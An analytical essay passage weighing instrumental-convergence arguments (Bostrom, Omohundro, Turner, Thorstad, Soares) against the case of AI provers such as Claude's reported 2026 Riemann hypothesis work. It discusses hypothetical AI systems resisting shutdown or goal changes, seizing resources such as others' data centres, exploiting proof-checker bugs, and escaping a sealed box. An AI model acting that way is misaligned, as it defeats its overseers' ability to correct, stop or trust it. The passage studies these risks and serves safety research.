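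Bostrom's book also has a version of Minsky's story. In this scenario, which Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes, an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity along the way. Another of Bostrom's examples, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, is a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π, a task that, unlike proving the Riemann hypothesis, can never be finished. Bostrom writes that in many situations such a system would have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources".

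### The premises

For a system that is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system's final goal is about the world, for example that a proof of the hypothesis exists.
2. It chooses whichever available action it expects to serve that goal best.
3. More computing power and more running time raise the chance of success.
4. The system can work this out, and some of its available actions would get it more of both.
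5. By the system's own standards, the gain is larger than whatever those actions cost.

The system therefore seeks resources and protects itself. The thesis is about convergence because the same argument applies if we replace the Riemann hypothesis with any other goal that more computing and more time would help achieve.

Omohundro argues for the premise that a system chooses the best available action. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending money without becoming better off by its own standards. Other agents can exploit such a fault, and a system that can modify itself has a reason to remove it. According to a theorem from economics, an agent with no faults of this kind behaves as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

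Philosophers have questioned whether real AI systems would pursue goals in this way. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, notes that it may not be obvious that AI systems are well described as having and optimising goals. Gallow asks why software couldn't play chess or calculate digits of π without wanting to, since most technology works without wanting anything. These are good reasons not to assume that every capable system has goals, but they leave open what a system that did have them would do.

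### A worked example with computing power

The premise about costs determines how much a system would take. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a system with c units of computing power finds its proof with probability

P = 1 − exp(−c/100)

A proof is worth 1 to the system and failure is worth 0. With 100 units of computing it succeeds 63% of the time, and with 500 units 99.3% of the time. The probability keeps rising but never reaches 1. If the system loses nothing by using more computing, another unit always helps, even if only slightly, so the system, like Minsky's machine, would not stop at any amount.

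Now suppose that each unit costs the system 0.001. It then maximises

1 − exp(−c/100) − 0.001c

One more unit raises the chance of success by about exp(−c/100)/100. This equals the cost when exp(−c/100) = 0.1, so c = 100 × ln 10, or about 230 units. The chance of success is then 90%.

| Units of computing | Chance of a proof | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.2% | 0.532 |
| 230 | 90.0% | 0.670 |
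| 300 | 95.0% | 0.650 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.493 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | about 0 |

The best amount of computing grows slowly as the price falls. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the best amount rises to about 460 units, and each further tenfold fall adds another 230. Even at a millionth of the original price, it is only about 1,600 units. For the digits of π, however, the thousandth unit of computing is as useful as the first. If each unit produces digits worth 0.002 and costs 0.001, every additional unit is worth buying, however many the system already has.

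The downside also has to matter to the system. If the developer pays the electricity bill and the system's goal doesn't include saving the developer money, the bill won't affect the system's choice. A delay might, and so might the risk that somebody notices and stops the search.

The figure of 230 depends on the system ordering all its computing in advance. If it can buy one unit at a time, the next unit always has nearly a 1% chance of success and costs 0.001, so it keeps buying until it finds the proof, which takes 100 units on average. But if the statement has no proof, the system never stops buying. The smooth curve is also a simplification, because a search may need a new idea as well as more computing.

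### When a shutdown matters

A system that is shut down loses the difference between what it expects to achieve if it keeps running and what it expects to achieve if it stops. Suppose it has no proof yet and 100 units of paid-for computing left when its operators decide to switch it off. Those units offer a 63% chance of success, so a shutdown would reduce its chance from 63% to zero. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up less than that, it has a reason to do so. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes the same point about survival in general. An AI with no instinct for self-preservation would still try to survive, because it probably wouldn't achieve its other goals otherwise.

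Once the system has found the proof and saved it, it has no reason to avoid being shut down, because it has nothing more to gain by running. It also has no reason to avoid shutdown before then if an identical copy will take over and use the remaining 100 units just as well.

A system may still have a little to gain after it finds a proof. If it estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the proof contains an error, further checking is worth at most 0.001 of the value of a correct proof. The system would keep checking for that gain if its actions carried no penalty, but with even a small penalty for resisting its operators, it would let them switch it off.

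Omohundro's robot is harder to satisfy because it values playing chess, and there is always another game to play. A program whose only goal is to win the present game has nothing left to protect after checkmate. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the argument conditionally. A player that wants good games of chess has a reason to stay switched on only if a shutdown would end its games.

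For the system, a change of goal can be as bad as a shutdown. If the operators redirect it to another conjecture while it still has a 63% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, it loses 0.63 in expected value, as judged by its current goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In his talk, Omohundro describes three exceptions, in which an agent might change its own goal. The goal might refer to the goal stored inside the system, so that rewriting it is the best way to satisfy it. The goal might take up so much memory that deleting parts of it is worthwhile. Or the agent might adopt a desire for revenge, and reveal it, to deter attackers.

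### What Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove about resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into theorems. Their agent acts in a universe divided into separate regions. The agent scores each region's final state and follows a plan with the highest possible total score. Its actions can use up resources and produce new ones. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

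A "cheap lunch" is their name for a plan within one region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Making solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels eventually repay it. Suppose that the agent is indifferent to a region with a cheap lunch, and that it can spare the resources to get started. They prove three results:

- At least one of the agent's best plans extracts resources from the region.
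- If the new resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans do.
- All of its best plans still do if it cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

The proof of the second result shows that any plan that extracts nothing from the region can be improved. Adding the cheap lunch sacrifices nothing the agent values, and the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere.

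A toy universe of bits illustrates the theorems. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and gives one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose there are two regions, A with bits 000 and B with bits 101, and the agent starts with no energy. It wants as many 1s as possible in A and is indifferent to B. If it leaves B alone, it can get only a single 1, by burning one bit of A to change another. It can change all three bits of A only if it burns all three bits of B, so every best plan destroys B.

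An agent that cares about region B can still disturb it. Suppose the agent values 1s equally in both regions, while the people who live in B like its pattern, 101, as it is. Every best plan burns or changes B's 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent never leaves a region alone, because it either uses the region for something else or rearranges it to suit its own goals.

They use the model to answer two objections. The first is that space has so many resources that a powerful AI would leave people alone. But an agent that mines asteroids can also use the Earth, and it will if it gains more from the Earth's resources than it uses up in taking them. Those resources include sunlight, which they estimate at about 10 million joules per square metre of land a day. The second objection is that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. The agent in the model does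 trade, but only while trade brings it more than force would.

Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, keeps the important condition in his summary that the resources must be worth more than what it takes to extract them. For an AI trying to prove a theorem, region B could be another company's data centre. If the AI's goal has nothing to do with who owns the computers, the model predicts that it would use them whenever that condition was met.

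Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge their model's limits. Their agent always finds the best plan, as if it knew everything about the universe, and they say the model can't be used to predict when a real system with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The agent also exists outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. The theorems are therefore mainly about resources and add little to the argument about shutdown.

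### Turner and colleagues on keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) studied shutdown more directly, in a model that Thorstad restates. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the next move, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the states, rather than assuming a particular arrangement, and asked which moves are optimal for most arrangements.

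A small decision tree shows how this works:

```
Start
├── shut down ──> Off
└── stay on
    ├── A
    ├── B
    └── C
```

The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches (Off, A, B or C), and it is patient enough that the extra step to A, B or C doesn't matter. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutting down is optimal only in the 6 where Off gets the 4, and staying on is optimal in the other 18.

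They define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from there if it chose well. In this tree, an agent that has stayed on can pick the best of three end states and gets 3.75 on average, compared with 2.5 for one that has shut down.

The general theorem compares two moves that lead to separate parts of the tree. If one move keeps open copies of all the futures that the other does, and perhaps more, it is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues write that agents which are optimal on average "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

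The theorem counts arrangements of rewards, but a particular system has only one. If its only goal is a proof that it has already found and saved, all four end states are equally good, so it has no reason to avoid Off.

### Gallow on random desires

Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that resources would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to gather resources. Likewise, a system that already knows Euclid's proof should simply write it down. But when nobody knows a proof, more computing may be the only way to get one.

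One reply is that gathering resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent system than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the system's desires. This is a good answer when we don't know those desires, but it is less effective against Minsky's example, where we know the machine wants only a proof and would not count the loss of the Earth as a drawback.

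In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper, Gallow tests the general thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random, without favouring any outcome over another. For any two complete plans, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. But Gallow finds that such an agent tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires in many simple cases, and to choose actions that give it more choices later.

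A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival, as one of Gallow's examples shows. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. Each time it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play, despite a one in six chance of dying.

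In the comments on the draft, a reader objected that the test should be whether most of the best plans begin by gaining some general advantage, not how two complete plans compare. A tree like Turner's shows the difference. Any two end states are equally likely to have the higher reward, but staying on leads to three of them and shutting down leads to one. Gallow agreed that having more plans of one kind creates a bias towards them, but replied that gaining new powers also makes the future less predictable, which creates an opposite bias. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

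The reader then described a case with neither bias. The agent makes a million small changes to a world it can predict perfectly. If it spends its first move on better technology, each later change can be ten times as large, though it still has the same number of options. The reader argued that the technology is worth a single move for nearly all random desires. This argument is persuasive when better tools take few moves to get and the agent has a long time to use them. But Gallow is right that the answer depends on the situation, so establishing the thesis requires looking at the decisions real systems would face.

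### Thorstad on what the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems show at most that agents have some reason to seek resources or keep their options open. To support a fear like Minsky's, they would have to show that a wide range of agents would seek resources to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Degree also matters in the computing example, where a small penalty determines whether the agent takes 230 units or a whole planet.

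Thorstad also objects that the theorems take almost no account of the people who design AI systems. In the toy universe of bits, designers could give a high weight to the region where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this, because their agent rearranges even the regions it values, but their answer assumes the designers get the pattern wrong. Supporters of the thesis think they probably would. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, current methods can give an AI a very wide range of final goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. If that is true, it is an important fact about AI training, but Thorstad is right that it doesn't follow from the theorems.

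The result about shutdown has a further problem. Thorstad imagines replacing the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With ten Dreamland states and three others, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 arrangements, or 77%. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there voluntarily, so developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are practically the same. But then counting states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the original argument, which also counts states, fails too.

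This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the simpler argument about the system with 100 units of computing left, because that argument starts from a known goal and doesn't rely on a count. That system loses a 63% chance of a proof whether it is shut down or reassigned to another task.

Thorstad has two remaining objections. First, the models describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so. Second, existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so we can't assume that a more capable system wouldn't understand that destroying humanity is wrong. A defender of the thesis can reply that a system may understand this without being motivated by it, which the orthogonality thesis allows. But Thorstad wants an argument that developers are likely to build such a system,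 and the theorems don't provide one.

### When the argument applies

The argument applies only to some systems, and one condition is that the system's goal must be about the world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. This is correct for a program like Deep Blue, which searches for good board positions, none of which represents its power supply. Omohundro's robot is different because it values games that take place in the world. Like Deep Blue, a program that searches for a sequence of Lean tactics can be designed without any goal about whether the world contains a proof.

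The exact wording of the goal matters too. Omohundro points out that a chess robot might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can change the number without playing chess.

The system also needs an open horizon, meaning it can still gain something later by continuing or by having more resources. A search for an unknown proof has an open horizon until it succeeds, and computing the digits of π has one forever. A system that values only the answer it gives within the next minute has almost none, so it would gain nothing from a data centre that takes a year to build.

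The third condition is that the system knows enough about its own situation, namely that it runs on computers, that other computers would help, and that people can switch it off. *If Anyone Builds It* includes this condition when it predicts that a superintelligence that understands its environment and "its own place within that environment" would want the universe's resources for itself. A system could know a great deal of number theory without knowing these facts about itself.

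Finally, the system must be able to take actions that gain it more than they use up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent has actions which produce more resources than they consume, and Turner and colleagues' prediction about resisting shutdown applies only where resistance is physically possible. An agent with a command line, a network connection and a budget may have such actions available, but a prover that can only submit tactics to Lean cannot buy a computer, even if one would be useful.

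## Does finding mathematics require goals that reach beyond the mathematics?

An AI system could probably find new proofs without having goals such as gathering computers or resisting being switched off, at least when people choose the problem and pay for the computing. It may have a reason to pursue such goals, but that doesn't mean it needs them to do mathematics. Hard problems do require persistence and good decisions about what to try next, and several writers argue that these qualities lead to wider goals. They argue well that persistence is necessary, but less convincingly that wider goals follow.

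### Four things people call drives

A subgoal inside a proof is a statement that a system proves on the way to another one. To prove Euclid's theorem, for example, it helps to show first that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. Every system that finds long proofs has subgoals like this and needs them only until the proof is complete.

Using a fixed amount of computing time well means putting it where it helps most. Suppose a prover has three hours for two conjectures, A and B. The first hour on A has a 40% chance of producing a proof, a second hour would add 20 percentage points, and a third would add 10. The first hour on B has a 30% chance, and a second would add 15 points. The best plan is two hours on A and one on B, which yields 0.9 proofs on average. A fourth hour, used on B, would add another 0.15. So a program can calculate exactly how much extra time would help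 without doing anything to get it.

Persistence means returning to a problem after a failure, and curiosity means looking into things that have no obvious use yet. Claude showed persistence when it tried 650 ideas in its first August session on the Riemann hypothesis. This kind of persistence does not require a desire to keep running. A system can try a new idea every time an old one fails and still stop when its operators end the session.

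Goals about the outside world concern things like computers, money and operators. A system with the goal of staying in operation, for example, has to represent that it runs on a machine somebody can switch off, and choose some of its actions for their effect on whether that happens.

Doing mathematics clearly requires subgoals, and budgeting and persistence help with hard problems. The disagreement is about whether a system that does these things well enough must also have goals about the outside world.

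### Planning without representing a shutdown

Chess programs are the simplest evidence that finding mathematics need not require goals that reach beyond the mathematics. AlphaZero will give up a piece for an advantage that appears many moves later, but the positions it evaluates contain only the state of the game, not the computer or the people watching. In the forum discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, one reader points out that a chess program will do nothing to stop you from flipping the board over or refusing to make its moves. The reader concludes that if such a program counts as wanting to win, then "wanting" tells us little about how an AI behaves in the real world, and if it doesn't, then an AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

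AlphaProof is similar. Its scoring favors short proofs, but no position in its search represents its chips losing power, so it can't favor a proof for keeping them running. It still did well on olympiad problems and helped settle an open Erdős problem.

These examples show that a system can plan well without having goals outside mathematics. They don't show that this holds for all of mathematics, because people or other programs gave AlphaProof its statements, and people wrote nearly all of its definitions. Most of the discoveries of 2026 also came from much broader systems. A general language model is trained on text about computers, companies and shutdowns, so it can represent its own shutdown even if proving a theorem doesn't require it to. People therefore have to keep its goals narrow through training or the way they use it, because they can't rely on it being ignorant of the world outside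 mathematics.

### Four designs with narrow goals

Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern quotes his description and argues against it. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but a tool only displays the result, while an agent takes the action. Google Maps works like a tool because it scores several routes and lets the driver choose. A mathematical tool might rank ten approaches to a conjecture and let a mathematician choose.

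Such a tool could still give dangerous advice. Gwern notes that its summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, and that users check less as they come to trust it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI itself may be the most useful resource its user has, so the best plan may be to let it act. If asked how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a good tool might well recommend running itself for six weeks with a command line and a thousand processors. This would be sound advice, and a person would still have to accept it, but the design doesn't ensure that people make good decisions.

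Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world in which general ability comes from many separate AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. In mathematics, one service could translate a statement into Lean, another could suggest lemmas, and another could search for proofs. Each would finish when it delivered its result, and none would need a plan for the whole project.

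Someone or something still has to divide up the work and decide what comes next. If one service did this for months and could call on all the others, the combination would be an agent, even if we called its parts services. Drexler doesn't dismiss this danger, and in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated".

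Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute that Soares now leads, imagined a much stricter design. A very capable AI sits in a sealed box and receives statements in the language of set theory. It may write proofs, but they go only to a simple, trusted checker, and people learn only whether the checker accepted one. For Euclid's theorem, they would see "proved" but not the proof's use of n! + 1. If the designers also hid how long each answer took, a thousand questions would release at most 1,000 bits (125 bytes), leaving the AI almost no way to influence anyone.

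This machine could have reported that the Riemann hypothesis was provable, so settling a conjecture doesn't require acting on the world. But mathematicians would learn nothing about why the hypothesis is true. And because the box restricts only what the AI can do, the AI could still have any goals, including getting out. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show whether a capable prover would have such goals.

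Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, try to remove the goals themselves. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and make predictions without trying to change anything. One part generates theories and estimates how probable each is, given the data. Another part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

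Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.8 and makes some answer 90% likely to be true, while the only alternative makes it 10% likely. The system reports that the answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. It has no reason to prefer that the answer be true, so it has no reason to make it true.

The exact sum is far too large to compute, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and its developers would need a training method that doesn't give it goals by accident. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to succeed and carrying it out. Mathematics adds another difficulty. The axioms already settle whether a proof exists, so more data about the world may not help much. The system mainly has to think longer, and either it or someone else has to decide what to think about.

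### Does solving hard problems amount to wanting?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't separate ability from goals as neatly as these designs require. They say an AI "wants" something when it behaves as though it does. *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It* describes such an AI as one that reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts to changes, whether or not it has feelings. In his essay, Soares borrows Yudkowsky's example of a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. We might start talking about that blender's goals, though we wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples.

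The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Long, difficult tasks bring obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that changes its target at every obstacle will not finish, so training on such tasks favours systems that keep returning to a target.
3. Returning to a target in this way is what Soares means by wanting.
4. The target a system learns need not be the one its developers intended.
5. When people try to shut the system down, it treats them as one more obstacle.

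In If Anyone Builds It, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* applies this to medical research. Perhaps a few simple drug discoveries could cure Alzheimer's disease. A cure for cancer seems more likely to need an AI that understands large areas of human biology, and a cure for ageing would surely need one that is persistent and strategic. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become more driven as companies train it on harder problems.

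The first three steps work well for mathematics. A prover that gave up at the first failed lemma would find few deep results, and we can call its persistence "wanting" if the word means only what Soares says it does. But Soares has in mind a large, surprising world that keeps disrupting plans, whereas the obstacles in mathematics are mostly mathematical. A proved lemma stays proved, and no rival can change the axioms. A mathematician has to cope with a great deal of ignorance but much less change, so a prover needs to know less about the world than a system that runs a laboratory.

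The fourth step concerns training, which Soares compares with evolution. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants but gave them separate desires for things like good meals and warm nights, and people later invented birth control. Similarly, a system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to pursue the checker's acceptance rather than a proof of the intended theorem. The two rarely differ when the checker is secure, but a system with access to a command line might look for a bug in the checker. This risk is real, though the learned goal would be a side effect of training, and the proofs wouldn't depend on it.

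The last step requires the most of the system, which must know that a shutdown is possible, have some way to prevent it, and still care about its target after the session ends. A system could be extremely good at getting past failed lemmas without meeting any of these conditions.

In the discussion of the essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects to its argument. A system that is good at finding the action that would produce the most X may be just as good at finding the one that would produce the most Y when asked. If so, people can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. He writes that arguments about danger depend on people being unable to control what the AI wants, and that the essay shifts from one meaning of "want" to another. Another reader compares a tool to a calculator, which maps inputs to outputs and has no goal outside that task, even if it is part of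 a larger system that does.

Soares had replied to this kind of objection in an earlier comment, which a reader quotes. He argued that a complete plan for biological research would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, which would make it far too large to write out in advance, so the planner has to stay involved. Christiano's side can answer that someone could ask for the best next action after each result, and for mathematics this seems right. But then the model and the program that keeps prompting it may together pursue a goal even if the model alone doesn't.

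Claude's August work on the zeta function was arranged like this, with a coordinator directing the other copies and a person prompting the coordinator. By Soares's definition, the arrangement as a whole wanted a result about the Riemann hypothesis. Wanting of this kind is compatible with control. The person could have ended the work by not sending another message, unless the coordinator had been willing and able to go on without him.

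One reader in the discussion observes that many human goals come and go without trying to protect themselves, and compares them to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't. A lemma is usually this type of goal. A prover that finds a better route should drop the lemma at once, and one that held on to its lemmas would be worse at its job. Another reader replies that the owners of the pie business still want money and status, and that these goals last. The reply is fair, and it returns us to the question of whether the final goal is a single theorem or an endless supply of them.

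### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that agents will outperform tools even if people can build useful ones. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, making everything else infinitely fast speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. A person who takes up half the time therefore limits the gain to a factor of two. As the AI gets faster, it becomes more tempting to remove the person. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, writing that laboratories are deliberately making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

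Waiting for people can slow down mathematical work too. In the August run, a useful finding went unused for twelve hours until Jarred Sumner asked for new directions. A system that decided for itself when to change direction might have saved most of that time. The economic argument is good evidence that people will build more independent mathematical agents, but it doesn't show that the mathematics requires them.

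His other argument, about intelligence, bears more directly on what mathematics needs. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose to only answer questions. It can also choose to act when that helps. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile and enough time to benefit from exploring.

Gwern uses "acting" mostly to mean things that happen inside the computer. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute. A learning system can choose which examples to study, since it learns much more from some than from others. It can also tune its own design, choose experiments, and stop an experiment early when the result is already clear. These choices make it better at understanding as well as at doing.

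This is a strong argument for letting a prover direct its own search. The two-thirds theorem depended on a subagent that departed from its brief after testing examples. A person who had to approve every calculation would have slowed it down, and a program that followed the brief exactly would have missed the result. Of the four things called drives, though, this is good use of a budget. In pure mathematics the most useful experiments are calculations, so a system can be an agent in Gwern's sense without acting on anything outside the computers it was given.

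Gwern would not accept that boundary as firm. He writes that there are only layers between the core of an algorithm and the outside world, and that the algorithm can do more as it controls more of them. That is true of computing power, since a prover that could rent another thousand processors might find a proof sooner. But the search would benefit just as much if somebody else rented them. The comparison between tools and agents shows that control over more resources is useful. Showing that the system itself must seek that control would require a case where people couldn't or wouldn't provide enough resources.

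### Curiosity about conjectures

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like the brain, argues that inventing concepts needs motivated exploration, because a concept nobody has yet comes with no examples to imitate. An inventor has to notice that something is odd or promising, decide to think about it, and keep working on it while it is still confusing. On this view, choosing a thought is like choosing an action, so a system that only predicts, with no motivation to pursue one line of thought over another, will not get far beyond the concepts it started with.

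The argument is persuasive about the need for exploration. Blind search is hopeless, as Poincaré pointed out, and a new definition may not prove worth the effort for a long time. But a system can be motivated to explore without having goals outside mathematics. Whether exploration can be kept separate from such goals in practice depends on how the system gets its curiosity, and a small working example exists.

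*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that generates its own reward by proposing conjectures its prover can barely prove. The paper describes mathematics as a game with intrinsic rewards, because the player has to choose which conjecture to work on.

Minimo starts with only the axioms of a subject and a neural network with random weights. The network both generates conjectures and guides the search for proofs. A random network would almost never write a meaningful statement, so a separate program lists the symbols that could come next in a valid one, and the network picks among them. After "2 + 3 =", for example, the next term has to be a number. Minimo abandons any conjecture still unfinished after about 150 symbols, which happens less than 10% of the time.

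Minimo then searches for a proof with the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero. It can do this because, unlike Lean, its proof environment Peano offers a finite list of moves at each point. If the search succeeds, Minimo measures how surprising the proof was by multiplying the probabilities its network gave to each step. Four steps at 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make 0.005, so that theorem was hard for the network, while four steps at 0.9 make about 0.66, which indicates an easy one. Minimo trains itself to pose hard conjectures. It also learns from the proofs, which makes old problems easier, so it has to find new ones.

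Most searches fail, especially early on, so Poesia and colleagues let Minimo relabel them. If it tries to prove the false statement 1 + 1 = 3 and derives 1 + 1 = 2 along the way, it can treat that part of the search as a successful proof of 1 + 1 = 2. It extracts hundreds of true statements and their proofs from failed searches this way. They ran Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, and it improved in all three. It also got better at proving theorems it had not seen in training, which came from a logic textbook and a teaching game about the natural numbers.

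Minimo's curiosity stays within mathematics. Its reward depends on whether it found a proof and how unlikely that proof was, and its only actions are writing conjectures and choosing steps in proofs. It has no information about the machine it runs on and no way to get a bigger one. The risk to worry about is mathematical, since it could spend all its time on hard but pointless statements.

Minimo's confinement comes from its design, however, not from curiosity itself. Suppose developers gave the same reward to a general language model with a command line and a network connection, and it planned for the total reward over many months. There would always be another conjecture, and more processors would let it prove harder ones, so seeking resources would make sense. Minimo avoids this because it can do so little and because Poesia and colleagues fixed how much searching it may do on each conjecture.

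Minimo also doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because it poses statements in a given language and doesn't build theories. Nobody has shown that curiosity confined to mathematics is enough for a system to invent a concept as useful as homology. But Byrnes gives no reason to think that a wish to stay in operation would help with that. A system seems to need a good sense of which mathematical ideas are worth pursuing.

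### Bostrom's scenario and the proof of November 2026

In 2014 Bostrom imagined an AI that tries to settle the Riemann hypothesis by turning the solar system into computing material. A dozen years later there is a proof, which we can compare with his scenario.

| | Bostrom's scenario | The proof by Alpöge and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The AI takes whatever matter it can reach | People supplied computers that already existed; the amount is undisclosed |
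| Direction | The AI makes every decision after the request | Alpöge chose the problem and the setting, and Claude supplied many later steps |
| Persistence | The AI's goal keeps it going | Alpöge had wanted a proof for years; Claude's own persistence is unknown |
| Contact with the outside world | The AI acts directly | Alpöge asked Anthropic about the timing and released the proof |

Alpöge provided much of the long-term motivation. Hindustan Times reports that he had been obsessed with the hypothesis since childhood, learned the tools he might need for it as a student, and thought he had decades to use them. He pulled all-nighters as the proof came together. The goals beyond the mathematics, such as finding time and computers for the project and publicizing it, were his or the company's.

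According to Anthropic, the August session on the zeta function was one conversation that lasted 54 hours over three days. The coordinator made no network requests, though some subagents went online to look for earlier papers. So the session produced a useful theorem, and most of the work needed nothing from outside except literature, computing that people had already provided, and an occasional message of encouragement.

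Bostrom's scenario is about a far more powerful system whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and which consumes a planet to do so. The November proof shows that this isn't necessary, but Bostrom never claimed it was, so the proof neither confirms nor refutes his scenario.

It is also weaker evidence than it appears for the claim that discovery needs no outside goals. A single system that found the proof without such goals would establish the claim, but we know only that people supplied the computing and the direction, not what goals Claude had. Without seeing Alpöge's prompts, outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever ran short of computing, whether it asked for more, or how it reacted when he stopped or redirected it.

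The proof cannot yet test Byrnes's claim about new concepts either, because it is still unclear whether the proof contains any. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* suggests that Claude didn't invent an entirely new kind of mathematics. But according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, leading mathematicians were only starting to understand the proof around the start of December.

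### The theorem as a warning sign

Some people had treated the Riemann hypothesis as a test of dangerous AI long before November. In December 2024 Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it, and to feel that way immediately rather than act surprised later. After the announcement he called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", in a post that thezvi reproduces. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material is not immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce material that is.

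He worries that the methods will carry over, because he thinks whatever made Claude good at proofs should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws a broader conclusion in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argues that other fields need special knowledge and context, but that a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back in them.

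Understanding AI gives equal weight to the opposite possibility, that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. The same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector points out that physics needs experiments to decide between theories that are all mathematically possible. It reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

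Yudkowsky's narrower claim holds up better against this reply than Wang's does. Proofs and programs both have quick, reliable tests, so a model can practise on millions of them. It can't practise wedding seating plans the same way, because nobody can hold millions of weddings to test them. So it is quite possible that AI will become extremely good at AI research, where many results are easy to measure, and stay mediocre at tasks whose results are hard to measure.

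Even if Yudkowsky is right, the warning is about ability. A more capable system would be better at getting resources or avoiding shutdown if it had a reason to, but greater mathematical skill wouldn't give it that reason. Its other training could. A prover that practises only on fixed statements with a fixed budget gains nothing by looking for more computers. But if an agent practises on month-long projects and scores higher when it finds extra computing power or works around an interruption, it is rewarded for the behaviour Soares fears. Developers may well train agents like that for commercial reasons, but they could train a system to find proofs without those rewards.

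## What have AI systems given mathematics or chess tasks been seen to do?

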